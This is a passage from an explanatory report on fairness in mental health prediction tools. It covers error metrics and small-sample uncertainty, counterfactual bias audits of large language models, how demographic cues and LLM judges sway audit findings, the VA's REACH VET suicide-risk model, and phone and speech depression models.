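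If a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, missing someone is the most serious error, so sensitivity matters most. If it can lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay, a false alarm can do real harm, so the false positive rate and PPV matter much more. In the example, such a policy would wrongly affect 95 people in group B to reach 40 who were depressed, and 90 people in group A to reach 80. A clinician who weighs a probability against other evidence needs calibration most, because a score of 20% should mean the same thing for every patient.

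Demographic parity is harder to justify here, since it would require a tool to flag equal shares of two groups even if depression were twice as common in one. It is still a useful warning sign when recorded diagnoses are unreliable. If household interviews suggest that two groups have similar rates of depression, but a tool flags one half as often, someone should find out why.

Equal error rates are also a limited test of fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform differently in different groups. As an invented example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each person a depression risk of either 5% or 50% and flags those at 50%. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 are at 50%. The model flags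 100 people who are depressed and misses 40 among the other 800, for a sensitivity of 71%. In a second group of the same size, only 100 people are at 50%, so the model flags 50 who are depressed and misses 45, for a sensitivity of 53%. The scores are equally well calibrated in both groups, but sensitivity is lower in the second because a larger share of its depressed people have few warning signs.

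To separate this effect from a fault in the model, Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing similar people across groups. The evaluator gives more weight to people in the whole population who resemble the smaller group, for instance in their symptoms, and checks whether a gap remains. A badly fitted model that ignores group membership can still pass this check, because it gives the same bad scores to similar people in both groups. The method can also fail when people's chance of being missing from the data depends on both their group and their illness. This is often true of mental health records, because they cover only people who reached a clinician.

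### Small groups and many comparisons

A measured gap between groups may be due to chance, and for minority groups it often could be. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the condition, so its margin of error depends on the number of true cases, not the total number of people in the study. The usual 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n true cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). With 25 true cases of depression and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 16 points either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 96%. At 64%, the tool would miss more than a third of people with depression.

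Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 246 true cases. At a base rate of 5%, this requires testing about 4,900 people from the group, and rarer outcomes, such as suicide attempts, require testing even more. Comparing two groups is harder because both figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, a study needs about 290 true cases in each group. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes how researchers can choose a sample size by setting a target precision within minority subgroups as well as for the whole sample.

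The problem gets worse when researchers look at overlapping identities, which they should do to find bias against, say, older Asian women. Four racial groups, three genders and three age bands make 36 combinations, so a study with 1,000 depressed people has only about 28 in each on average, and in practice the smallest have far fewer. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that in a census dataset fairness researchers often use, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had just one.

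Small groups make a tool look more biased than it is, because random error spreads out their results. Lum and colleagues showed that the variance between groups in measured performance equals, on average, the true variance plus the average variance from sampling error. If a tool had a sensitivity of exactly 80% in each of ten groups and was tested on 25 true cases per group, the best and worst results would typically be about 25 percentage points apart. Lum and colleagues propose an estimator that subtracts the sampling variance. When they applied it to the census data, a disparity that had been statistically significant under standard methods no longer was. They also warn against dropping small groups from the analysis, because this excludes people who are already marginalised.

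Testing many groups creates another source of false findings. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference when none exists. Statistical corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes real differences in small groups even harder to detect. Researchers can limit these problems by choosing a few main comparisons before they see the data. A non-significant result does not by itself show that the groups fare equally well, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

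### The counterfactual audit, step by step

For LLMs, researchers can avoid some of these problems with a counterfactual audit, because the groups cannot differ in how ill they are. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) provides an unusually detailed example. It concerns pain, but the same steps would work for a psychiatric case.

1. The researchers choose cases in which identity should not affect the right answer and the answer is not obvious. Young and Matthews first stated each patient's own pain rating, but removed it after a pilot showed that the models were anchoring on it. McCalla and colleagues wrote half of their eating disorder vignettes to be ambiguous, since a textbook case leaves little room for a stereotype to matter.
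2. They choose the groups and a way to signal them. Young and Matthews presented each case as eight patients, combining four races with two sexes, and compared the other seven with a White man. They stated the identity outright in one version and gave only a name in the other, with at least two names per group so that the quirks of a single name could not pass for an effect of race.
3. They keep every other word the same and run each prompt several times, because LLMs choose their words partly at random. Where possible they use the same "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, for both patients in a pair.
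4. They measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the prompt does not. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. If a change of race altered the answer in 9% of pairs, that would be hardly any evidence of bias.
5. They calculate the average difference between each patient and the reference patient, then correct for the number of comparisons.
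6. They report how small a difference the audit could have detected.

The number of cases matters more in step 5 than the number of responses. Young and Matthews wrote six cases for their first study. They later tested the case averages by calculating how often randomly reversing the direction of each case's difference would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. Six cases allow only 64 patterns of direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A standard correction for seven comparisons requires at least one p-value below about 0.007. No effect on those six cases could have passed, however large it was and however many times the models answered. The second study therefore added 50 cases written by a clinician.

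That study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, many of them small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study, and every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

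### Labels, names, dialect and conversation history

Most audits signal a user's identity in only one way, which is a problem if different signals have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to seek medical care for a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through an explicit label, a first name, or real earlier conversations by people from that group. For race, they also translated the question into African American Language. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the much stronger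 GPT-5.2.

The team also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows GPT-5.2's results and the main drawback of each cue.

| Cue | Black-cued prompts where GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | Rare in real use, and may prompt an unusually careful answer |
| First name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names | Also suggests social class |
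| Dialect | 9.7% | Changes the wording and reading level of the question |
| Conversation history | Below 2% | Topic, length and style differ too |

The models' answers depended more on how the researchers signalled a user's group than on which group it was. The researchers measured how each cue shifted a model's answers compared with the same question without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when both groups were signalled in the same way (1 would be an identical pattern), but the correlation was only about 0.66 when the same group was signalled in different ways. Dialect was the least similar to the other cues, with a correlation of about 0.49.

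These differences can reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got the higher outcome with at least one cue and the lower outcome with another, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time, and about the gender difference 23% of the time. These percentages measure disagreement, not error, because the majority may be wrong. With so many prompts, even very small differences can be statistically significant. Still, the result is strong evidence against judging a model biased or unbiased from names alone, especially since names tended to show almost no average difference between Black and White users.

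A cue can also change a model's answer without the model identifying the user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American Language was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial disparities in this model than in the other two. Reading level helped to predict the answers in every combination of model and task, so the model may have been responding to simpler or less standard English. Developers would not solve this problem by training a model to ignore stated race.

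Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with more tasks and seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared six cues: labels and names, each placed in either the user's message or the background instructions, and conversations that were either real or written by an LLM. Answers were highly correlated across the cues, but the differences between groups varied enough to change findings about bias. The most explicit cues produced the largest differences, so an audit based on labels could exaggerate the bias that ordinary users face. Labels are realistic for clinicians' notes, however, because these often begin with the patient's age, race and sex.

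This comparison leaves out some groups because there are no name cues for them. Weeber and colleagues had no names for non-binary people, so they used names common to men and women and relabelled the group "unisex". Names also reveal little about sexual orientation or disability. For these groups, auditors have to state the identity or mention something that implies it, such as a woman's wife, and that detail may itself be relevant to the person's distress.

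### Inserted identities and real users

The messages in a counterfactual audit may not resemble what people in the group write. Researchers can use real messages instead, but then the groups differ in what they write as well as in identity. Suppose a chatbot gives a crisis number in reply to 50% of messages that mention self-harm and 10% of those that do not. If 40% of one group's messages and 20% of another's mention self-harm, the first group gets the number 26% of the time and the second 18%. This gap comes entirely from how often each group mentions self-harm, since the chatbot's reply rates for each type of message are the same for both groups.

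Researchers can adjust for content by comparing only messages about similar problems. This can remove differences caused by what people write about, but it can also hide real bias. If a chatbot replies badly to anyone who describes racism, most of the people it fails will be from racial minorities, yet a comparison of only messages about racism will show no gap between groups. It is better to report both results, since the unadjusted one describes what each group receives and the adjusted one helps explain it.

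Adding real conversation history to a fixed question only partly separates a person's identity from what they talked about. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations for each group and did not control their topics, so a difference between groups could reflect what those few people happened to discuss. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 sets of conversations from each of two datasets, and matched the conversations in one dataset by their opening prompt. They cite later work that found the topic of the earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice.

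LLM-written conversations are cheaper, but they may caricature the people in them. Weeber and colleagues cite a comparison in which LLMs gave their invented people far more racial markers and culturally coded language than human writers did. An audit that relied on them could end up measuring how one model responds to another's stereotypes.

### What the test leaves out

Many audits force the model to give a single answer, such as yes or no, because this is easy to count. Tonneau and colleagues used this method and acknowledge that it leaves out tone, explanation and safety advice. A model could tell two people "yes, see a doctor", but in a sympathetic tone to one and a lecturing tone to the other. In a conversation about distress, that difference may account for much of the harm or benefit. Forced answers may also differ from what the model would have written freely, though other studies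 have found that the choice of cue affects open-ended answers too.

Single-turn tests are similarly limited because a small difference in the first reply could grow or disappear later in the conversation. Someone in distress may exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot and reveal their identity halfway through. Tonneau and colleagues also note that they accessed GPT-5.2 through the developer interface. The consumer app may add hidden instructions and filters that change the replies.

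Researchers also often lack a trustworthy diagnosis to check a tool's answer against. Without one, a counterfactual audit can show that a diagnosis changed with the patient's race, but not which version was wrong. Studies that use real people need such a diagnosis even more, and few have one. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 papers that used language models to detect mental health conditions in real text. In 137 of them, the researchers identified the conditions by a method of their own, such as searching for keywords, or did not explain how they did it. Only 17 specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels.

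One popular dataset that Bleuze describes counts Reddit users as depressed if they wrote that they had been diagnosed with depression. Its comparison group includes people who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis. Anyone there who is depressed but undiagnosed is put in the wrong group, which can clearly lead to label bias.

### Questionnaires that work differently across groups

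Researchers often check a tool's results against a questionnaire because questionnaires are cheaper than interviews. This assumes that equally depressed people will give similar answers whatever group they belong to. When their answers differ by group, psychologists call it differential item functioning. If members of one group are less willing to admit to hopelessness, for example, they will score too low on that question, and a tool that correctly identifies them as depressed will appear to raise false alarms.

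The evidence on the PHQ-9 is fairly reassuring for the groups researchers have tested. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, studied 1,012 English-speaking Americans of more than one race or ethnicity. The questionnaire worked the same way for those with and without White ancestry, but answers to the question about death and self-harm varied between generations. *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found few such differences between groups in national samples totaling 6,054 people from the United Kingdom, Ireland, Spain and Italy.

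The evidence is weaker for other groups and instruments. *PATIENT-REPORTED OUTCOME MEASURES FOR DEPRESSIVE SYMPTOMS IN ADULTS WITH SPINAL CORD INJURY*, a systematic review, found ten reports on whether depression questionnaires work equally well across groups or languages, but most had not used or fully reported the formal tests needed to tell. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*, which looked at ratings by trained observers, identified three items that worked differently for Black, Asian and White people, including how much the person speaks and whether they offer information.

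These tests cover only the questions on the form, so even a clean result cannot show whether the form leaves out symptoms.

### When an LLM is the judge

Researchers often use LLM judges because people can't read hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the results depend on the judge. They simulated mental health patients who varied in race, gender, medical history and writing style, and collected 29,256 answers from three small models. They then used three LLM judges, also small, to label whether each answer suggested managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or seeing a specialist.

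The judges agreed little more often than chance would predict. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.118. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly want at least 0.60 from human raters. The percentage of matching answers can be high even when kappa is low. Two of the judges, Llama and OLMo, agreed on 97.6% of answers about tests and specialists, but their kappa was 0.000 because both said "no" almost every time and they did not agree on which few answers deserved a "yes".

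This kind of disagreement can reverse a finding. Liu and colleagues compared replies to detailed messages with replies to less detailed ones. By OLMo's scoring, the less detailed messages led to more advice to seek care, while by Qwen's scoring of the same replies, they led to less. Both results were statistically significant, but significance shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance under that judge's scoring. It cannot show that the scoring is right or that another judge's scoring would give the same result.

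The judges' scores showed no significant differences in treatment advice by race or gender. This is weak evidence that the models treated everyone alike, because the scoring was so unreliable and random errors tend to make real differences harder to detect. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stronger judges might well agree more, but agreement would not make them correct, since judges trained on similar text could share the same bias. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. A sample scored by clinicians, ideally including some from the groups being compared, would provide a check that adding more LLM judges cannot.

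### How seldom researchers compare groups

Most research on predicting mental health conditions from text does not yet face these difficulties because it does not compare performance between groups. Of the 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that Bleuze reviewed, 187 reported standard measures such as accuracy or sensitivity. Only 43 gave any demographic information about the people in the data, and 11 mentioned race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five papers (2.5%) raised the question of fairness between groups, and only some of those reported separate results for each group.

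Most of the papers in the review used older models, BERT or its relatives, and only ten used GPT-4. The review also leaves out chatbots that offer support, and its count would miss any team that compared groups without reporting it. Still, many of these teams probably could not have compared groups, because two thirds of the papers used posts from social media and online forums, which generally come without demographic information. Of the 201 papers, 122 did not say how many people their data came from.

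## Models that predict depression and suicide risk

Research on predicting mental illness from text seldom compares groups, but some studies of health records, phone data and recorded speech do. The kinds of error they find vary. One suicide model missed a far larger share of suicides among Black patients than among White patients, while a depression model based on phone data was more likely to wrongly label healthy people as depressed if they were poor or unemployed.

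### From a record to an offer of help

REACH VET, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) programme, shows how a record becomes a score. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, describe its first version as a logistic regression with 61 inputs. It estimates p, a patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days, from this formula:

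log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁

Each x is a fact from the record, such as a recent suicide attempt, and each b is a weight that the model learned from past deaths. For a yes-or-no fact, the weight multiplies the patient's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting odds are 1 in 50,000, a recent attempt multiplies them by 10, and a recent psychiatric discharge multiplies them by 4. The estimated risk for a patient with both is about 40 in 50,000, or 0.08%.

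Each month the programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, about 6,300 people out of 6.3 million. A coordinator finds their names on a dashboard and alerts their clinicians, who review the patients' care and contact them. The conversation has no script, but Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that the clinician typically tells the veteran about the elevated risk and offers resources.

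This cut-off selects a set share of patients rather than everyone above a certain level of risk. A veteran's chance of getting a call therefore depends partly on other patients' scores, and a weight that raises one group's scores pushes some members of other groups off the list. The programme applies the cut-off separately at each facility, so the same score could lead to a call at one hospital but not at another.

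Models that use phone or speech data need an extra step, because GPS readings and sound files contain no obvious variables for a model to use. Researchers first summarise the raw data as features, such as how regular a person's daily movements are or how much the pitch of their voice varies. The model then learns which features are associated with depression, which is usually measured by a questionnaire.

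### Suicide after a mental health visit

In 2021 Yates Coley, Gregory Simon and colleagues published a comparison of suicide prediction models' performance by race in *JAMA Psychiatry*. It covered nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven US health systems from 2009 to 2017. Within 90 days of 3,143 of those visits, the patient died by suicide. There were 768 such deaths, because many of these patients had several visits shortly before they died. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its data are old and health systems have changed their models.

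The team trained two models on half the patients and tested them on the other half. One was a logistic regression that discarded weak predictors, and the other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can detect combinations of factors. According to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), the inputs included race, insurance type, diagnoses, prescriptions, past attempts and answers to the PHQ-9.

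The table shows each model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen visit followed by suicide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
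| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

Both models ranked risk among Hispanic and Asian patients at least as accurately as among White patients. The gap for Black patients looks much worse when measured by missed cases. With a cut-off at the 90th percentile of risk, the logistic regression flagged 62.2% of the visits by White patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10.0% of those by Black patients and 27.5% of those by patients with no recorded race.

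The model ranked Black patients fairly well but still missed nearly all of those who died, probably because the AUC within a group compares its members only with each other, while the cut-off is the same for all patients. The recorded suicide rate after visits by Black patients was about a fifth of the rate for White patients. A model that learns this difference will give Black patients lower scores overall, so even the highest-scoring among them may fall below the common cut-off.

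The figure of 10.0% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 23%. Only 65 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide, and about half of those would have been in the test data. If these patients had the average number of visits, the estimate is based on roughly eight people. The result for patients with no recorded race is more certain, with an interval from 21.0% to 34.7%. It is worrying because their suicide rate was the highest of any group. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, wondered in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrusted the health system or had too little contact with it for anyone to record their race.

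One possible cause is that smaller groups had too few cases, since accuracy for White patients, the largest group, has the most influence on training, as Coley told the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021). Another is that Black and Native American patients face more barriers to care and get fewer diagnoses, which gives the model less data about them. Simon said the team could not tell which cause was responsible. The team had expected the random forest to do better across groups because it can learn that a predictor matters more in one group than another, but it did no better.

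The death records may also be wrong. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded either as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. The odds of the "undetermined" label were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, after adjustment for factors such as age and education. Some of those deaths were surely accidents, so the ratio does not measure how many suicides were missed. But if many were missed, the records would have label bias, and the model would underestimate the risk for Black patients.

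Later studies have not settled how large the gap is. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* found lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients, and in some tests the models identified none of the Black patients who had attempted suicide. But the primary care test set included only one such patient, so sensitivity for Black patients there could only be 0% or 100%. The test set from mental health care included twelve. The poor result for Hispanic patients also conflicts with Coley's results.

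Native American patients have been nearly absent from some of the samples used to test suicide risk models. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the validation sample for a Vanderbilt University model had 77,973 patients, with none reported as American Indian or Alaska Native. In the sample for another model, American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 1.1% of the visits.

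### REACH VET and the veterans it leaves out

REACH VET matters more than most research models because its scores have determined who gets a call since 2017. It had identified more than 130,000 veterans by September 2025, but it flags very few of those who die by suicide. Harris and colleagues recalculated its scores for five months of 2018 and found that an average of 179 patients died by suicide each month, of whom 3.4 were in the flagged group, a sensitivity of about 1.9%.

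The cut-off partly explains why so few flags were correct. With about 180 deaths a month and 6,300 flags, even a perfect model could be right for only 2.8% of the people it flagged. This model was right for 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. It did better when the team also counted suicide attempts. Within the month, 5.2% of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide, and these patients accounted for 14.5% of all such events.

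#### The dispute over women and White men

In 2024 the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project used VA documents to identify the model's 61 inputs in *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. Being male raised a veteran's score, especially for White men. Being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" also raised it. The model had no such inputs for any group of women, so divorce raised a man's score but not a woman's.

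The model left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma when the VA screens them. The model also left out sexual orientation and gender identity, even though the VA's own researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

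Miller replied that the VA had considered sexual trauma among hundreds of variables, but that it was not one of the most powerful predictors. He said that divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports that a spokesperson told Government Executive that the model prioritised those at highest risk rather than men, and that the VA had tested it for fairness across demographic groups.

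The VA is right that male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate, so a well-calibrated model should give them higher scores on average and will flag a smaller share of women. But low predictive power in the whole population is a poor reason to leave out a factor that matters mainly to women. Women are about 800,000 of the 9 million people the VA serves, so a variable could greatly improve predictions for them and still be dropped because it barely changes the model's overall accuracy.

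Determining how many women the model wrongly passed over would take error rates for women and men, not just a list of inputs, and the VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on those flagged. A model can also flag members of a group without having a variable for that group. This model had no input for involvement with the criminal justice system, but Harris and colleagues found that veterans with recent involvement made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged. Other parts of their records had evidently raised their scores. The model caught about 18% of suicides in this group, compared with 1.9% overall, though the estimate is very imprecise because there were only 3.4 deaths a month.

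Adding missing information to a model may help less than hoped. *Retraining the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* found that retraining on veterans with legal involvement improved predictions more than adding variables about that involvement. Even so, the retrained model correctly flagged about five more patients a month, all of whom attempted suicide, and identified no more of the patients who died.

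#### The revised model

The VA switched to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, a scientist in the VA's suicide prevention office. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors. It also drops race and ethnicity, as *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports, so a White veteran no longer scores higher than a Black veteran whose record is otherwise the same.

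Dropping race removes the most direct form of unequal treatment but does not guarantee equal accuracy. If Black veterans have fewer diagnoses on record for the same degree of distress, the model will still underestimate their risk. The new model also uses information about the area where a veteran lives, which can partly stand in for race.

There is some evidence that the revised model works about equally well for different groups. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on data from more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2019. It reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups". The population is very large, but the result comes from the model's developers, and the summary gives no error rates by group. Independent researchers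 would struggle to check the result using deaths alone, because about 41 veterans flagged by the old model died by suicide each year, far too few to divide by race and sex. Suicide attempts are common enough to make the comparison feasible.

#### What being flagged achieves

All the measured effects are from the first version. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, John McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged veterans with those just below the cut-off and with similar patients from before the programme began. Flagged veterans completed more outpatient appointments and were more likely to get a safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and about 5% fewer documented suicide attempts.

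The programme had no detectable effect on deaths by suicide, and McCarthy cites a 2025 follow-up that also found none. Few flagged veterans die in any month, so a real effect on deaths could be too small to detect. The results are averages over everyone flagged, most of whom are men, so they do not show whether women or Black veterans benefited as much.

### When movement means different things

Health records gain data only when someone sees a clinician, whereas phones collect it all day. Phone data could therefore help groups with poor access to care, provided that behaviour is linked to depression in the same way in each group. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with 650 Americans whose Android phones logged their location and screen use for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. A random forest used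 two weeks of data at a time to predict whether a person would reach the PHQ-8 threshold for moderate depression.

The model performed poorly overall, with an AUC of 0.55. It was no better than chance for Black participants (0.50) and slightly worse than chance for people with family incomes below $20,000 (0.46), the unemployed (0.46) and the uninsured (0.45).

The team also compared people across groups, as a shared cut-off does. When a healthy unemployed person was compared with a depressed person who was not unemployed, the model gave the depressed person the higher score only 38% of the time. It did so 48% of the time when the healthy person was Black and the depressed person was of another race. The model made the opposite mistake with people who had jobs, often scoring those who were depressed below healthier people.

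The likely reason is that the same behavior was linked to better mental health in some groups and worse in others. The model had learned to associate regular daily movement with better mental health. This held for employed people and those on middle incomes, but among people on disability benefits or very low incomes, more regular movement went with more depression. Adler and colleagues suggest that poor people's trips may be more stressful, for example because they involve dealing with benefits offices. During the pandemic, regular travel could also mean a job that exposed the person to infection. Similarly, heavy morning phone use went with less depression at ages 18 to 25 but more at 65 to 74.

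This explanation is more convincing for income and employment than for race. Once the team adjusted for the other characteristics, average scores differed between racial groups by at most three percentage points. Only 61 participants were Black and 22 were Asian. The study's confidence intervals come from reshuffling the same people into different training and test sets, so they understate how much the results could differ in another sample. However, the team found no sign that smaller groups fared worse simply because they were small, which suggests that collecting more data would not fully solve the problem.

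A much simpler method, which assumed that each person's first questionnaire score would never change, achieved an AUC above 0.80. The questionnaire was therefore far more informative than the phone data.

### Voices that differ for other reasons

Depression can make speech quieter, slower and more monotonous. But voices also vary with sex, language and accent, and a model may mistake these differences for symptoms. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) looked for this error in two small datasets.

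The first dataset had 229 recordings of public speaking by 30 native English speakers (15 White, nine Hispanic and six Black). A linear regression estimated each speaker's anxiety from pitch, loudness and two measures of irregular vibration in the voice. Its errors were largest for Black speakers, whose anxiety it overestimated. Black women rated their own anxiety at 41.6 on average, while the model estimated 50.1. Black men rated theirs at 44.3, and the model estimated 51.3. The model underestimated Hispanic speakers' anxiety.

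The model failed here by giving almost everyone a middling anxiety score. Its average estimate was between 50 and 52 for every combination of race and sex. This was close to the real averages for White speakers, which were near 50, but it hid the differences in Black and Hispanic speakers. At least one measure of irregular vocal vibration was higher in Black and Hispanic speakers than in White speakers of the same sex, but these differences did not correspond to who was anxious.

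Yang and colleagues' study included only six Black speakers, too few to represent Black Americans, and its statistical tests treated several recordings of one person as if they came from different people. The study also cannot show how the model handles foreign accents, because the researchers left out the dataset's non-native speakers, whose accents would have complicated the comparison.

The second dataset had interviews with 63 men and 44 women, 31 of whom had depression. Using all the acoustic features, the model performed close to chance for both sexes and identified one woman and one man as depressed. When the team changed which features the model used, accuracy was sometimes higher for men and sometimes for women. The five features most strongly linked to depression, four of them measures of pitch, were also among the 20 that best distinguished men from women. The model could therefore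 plausibly confuse sex with symptoms, but because the gap changed direction, the results are weak evidence of a consistent bias against either sex.

A larger study found little difference by sex. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* used recordings from 865 people in the general population and tested its models on 131 of them. Detection of depression and insomnia was most consistent between men and women, somewhat less consistent between age groups, and least consistent between levels of education. Anxiety detection was less accurate overall and unequal between groups. With only 131 people in the test set, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap, but it is still better evidence on sex than the 107 interviews. Neither study provides much evidence about race or language, and *A systematic review on automated clinical depression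 diagnosis* notes that most clinical datasets in this field are small and limited to English-speaking adults.

### What a missed case and a false alarm cost

Patients whom REACH VET misses do not get the phone call, care review or safety plan that follows a flag. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* reports that the programme misses more than 90% of VA patients who die by suicide. The programme has not measurably reduced deaths, so we cannot conclude that a flag would have saved these patients. They more clearly miss out on extra care and a modest reduction in the chance of an attempt.

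Being missed by a model does more harm to people who have no other route to help. Evan Carey, a VA official, told Congress in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that veterans' care does not depend only on a flag, because the VA also screens them regularly. But McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. If a model misses a patient who rarely sees a clinician, or who does not trust one enough to answer that question honestly, screening may miss the patient too. A missed case can also do harm if a clinician is reassured by the lack of a flag, because patients outside the flagged group can still be at very high risk, as Harris and colleagues note.

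False alarms do little harm when the response is gentle. Most veterans whom REACH VET flags will not attempt suicide that month, but many are seriously ill and could use the help anyway. For the rest, a flag may lead to an upsetting conversation and a note in their file. The drop in psychiatric admissions also suggests that flags do not generally put people in hospital. But each call takes staff time away from other patients. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that overestimating depression risk in healthy people on low incomes diverts care from others who need it.

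The same error rate would be much harder to defend if a flag could lead to a police visit. Suppose a health system sent officers to check on every flagged person who did not answer the phone, and that these people were at the same risk as the rest of REACH VET's flagged group. About 18 of every 19 visits would be to someone who was not going to attempt suicide that month. A visit can frighten or humiliate the person, and it can end in the use of force or in an involuntary hospital stay, which may leave them with a large bill, lost wages or even no job. They may then hide suicidal thoughts from the next clinician who asks. People from groups with a history of bad encounters with the police have more reason to fear such a visit, so they could be worse off even if the false positive rate were the same for every group.

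## Dialect, language and culture in the expression of distress

Words can be a sign of depression in one group but not in another, as with the phone habits that Adler and colleagues measured. A model learns which words go with depression from the people in its training data, so it can misjudge someone who expresses distress in different words or as physical complaints, or whose writing hardly shows it. It can also fail because its training data contains too little text in a language, or because it has learned prejudices about the people who speak that language. Adding more text should help with the shortage but may not reduce the prejudice.

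### When a marker stops working

The best-known marker of depression in language is greater use of "I", "me" and "my". *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* (2021), a review of earlier reviews, describes the link as fairly weak but well replicated, and cites a meta-analysis suggesting that it holds equally in different groups of people.

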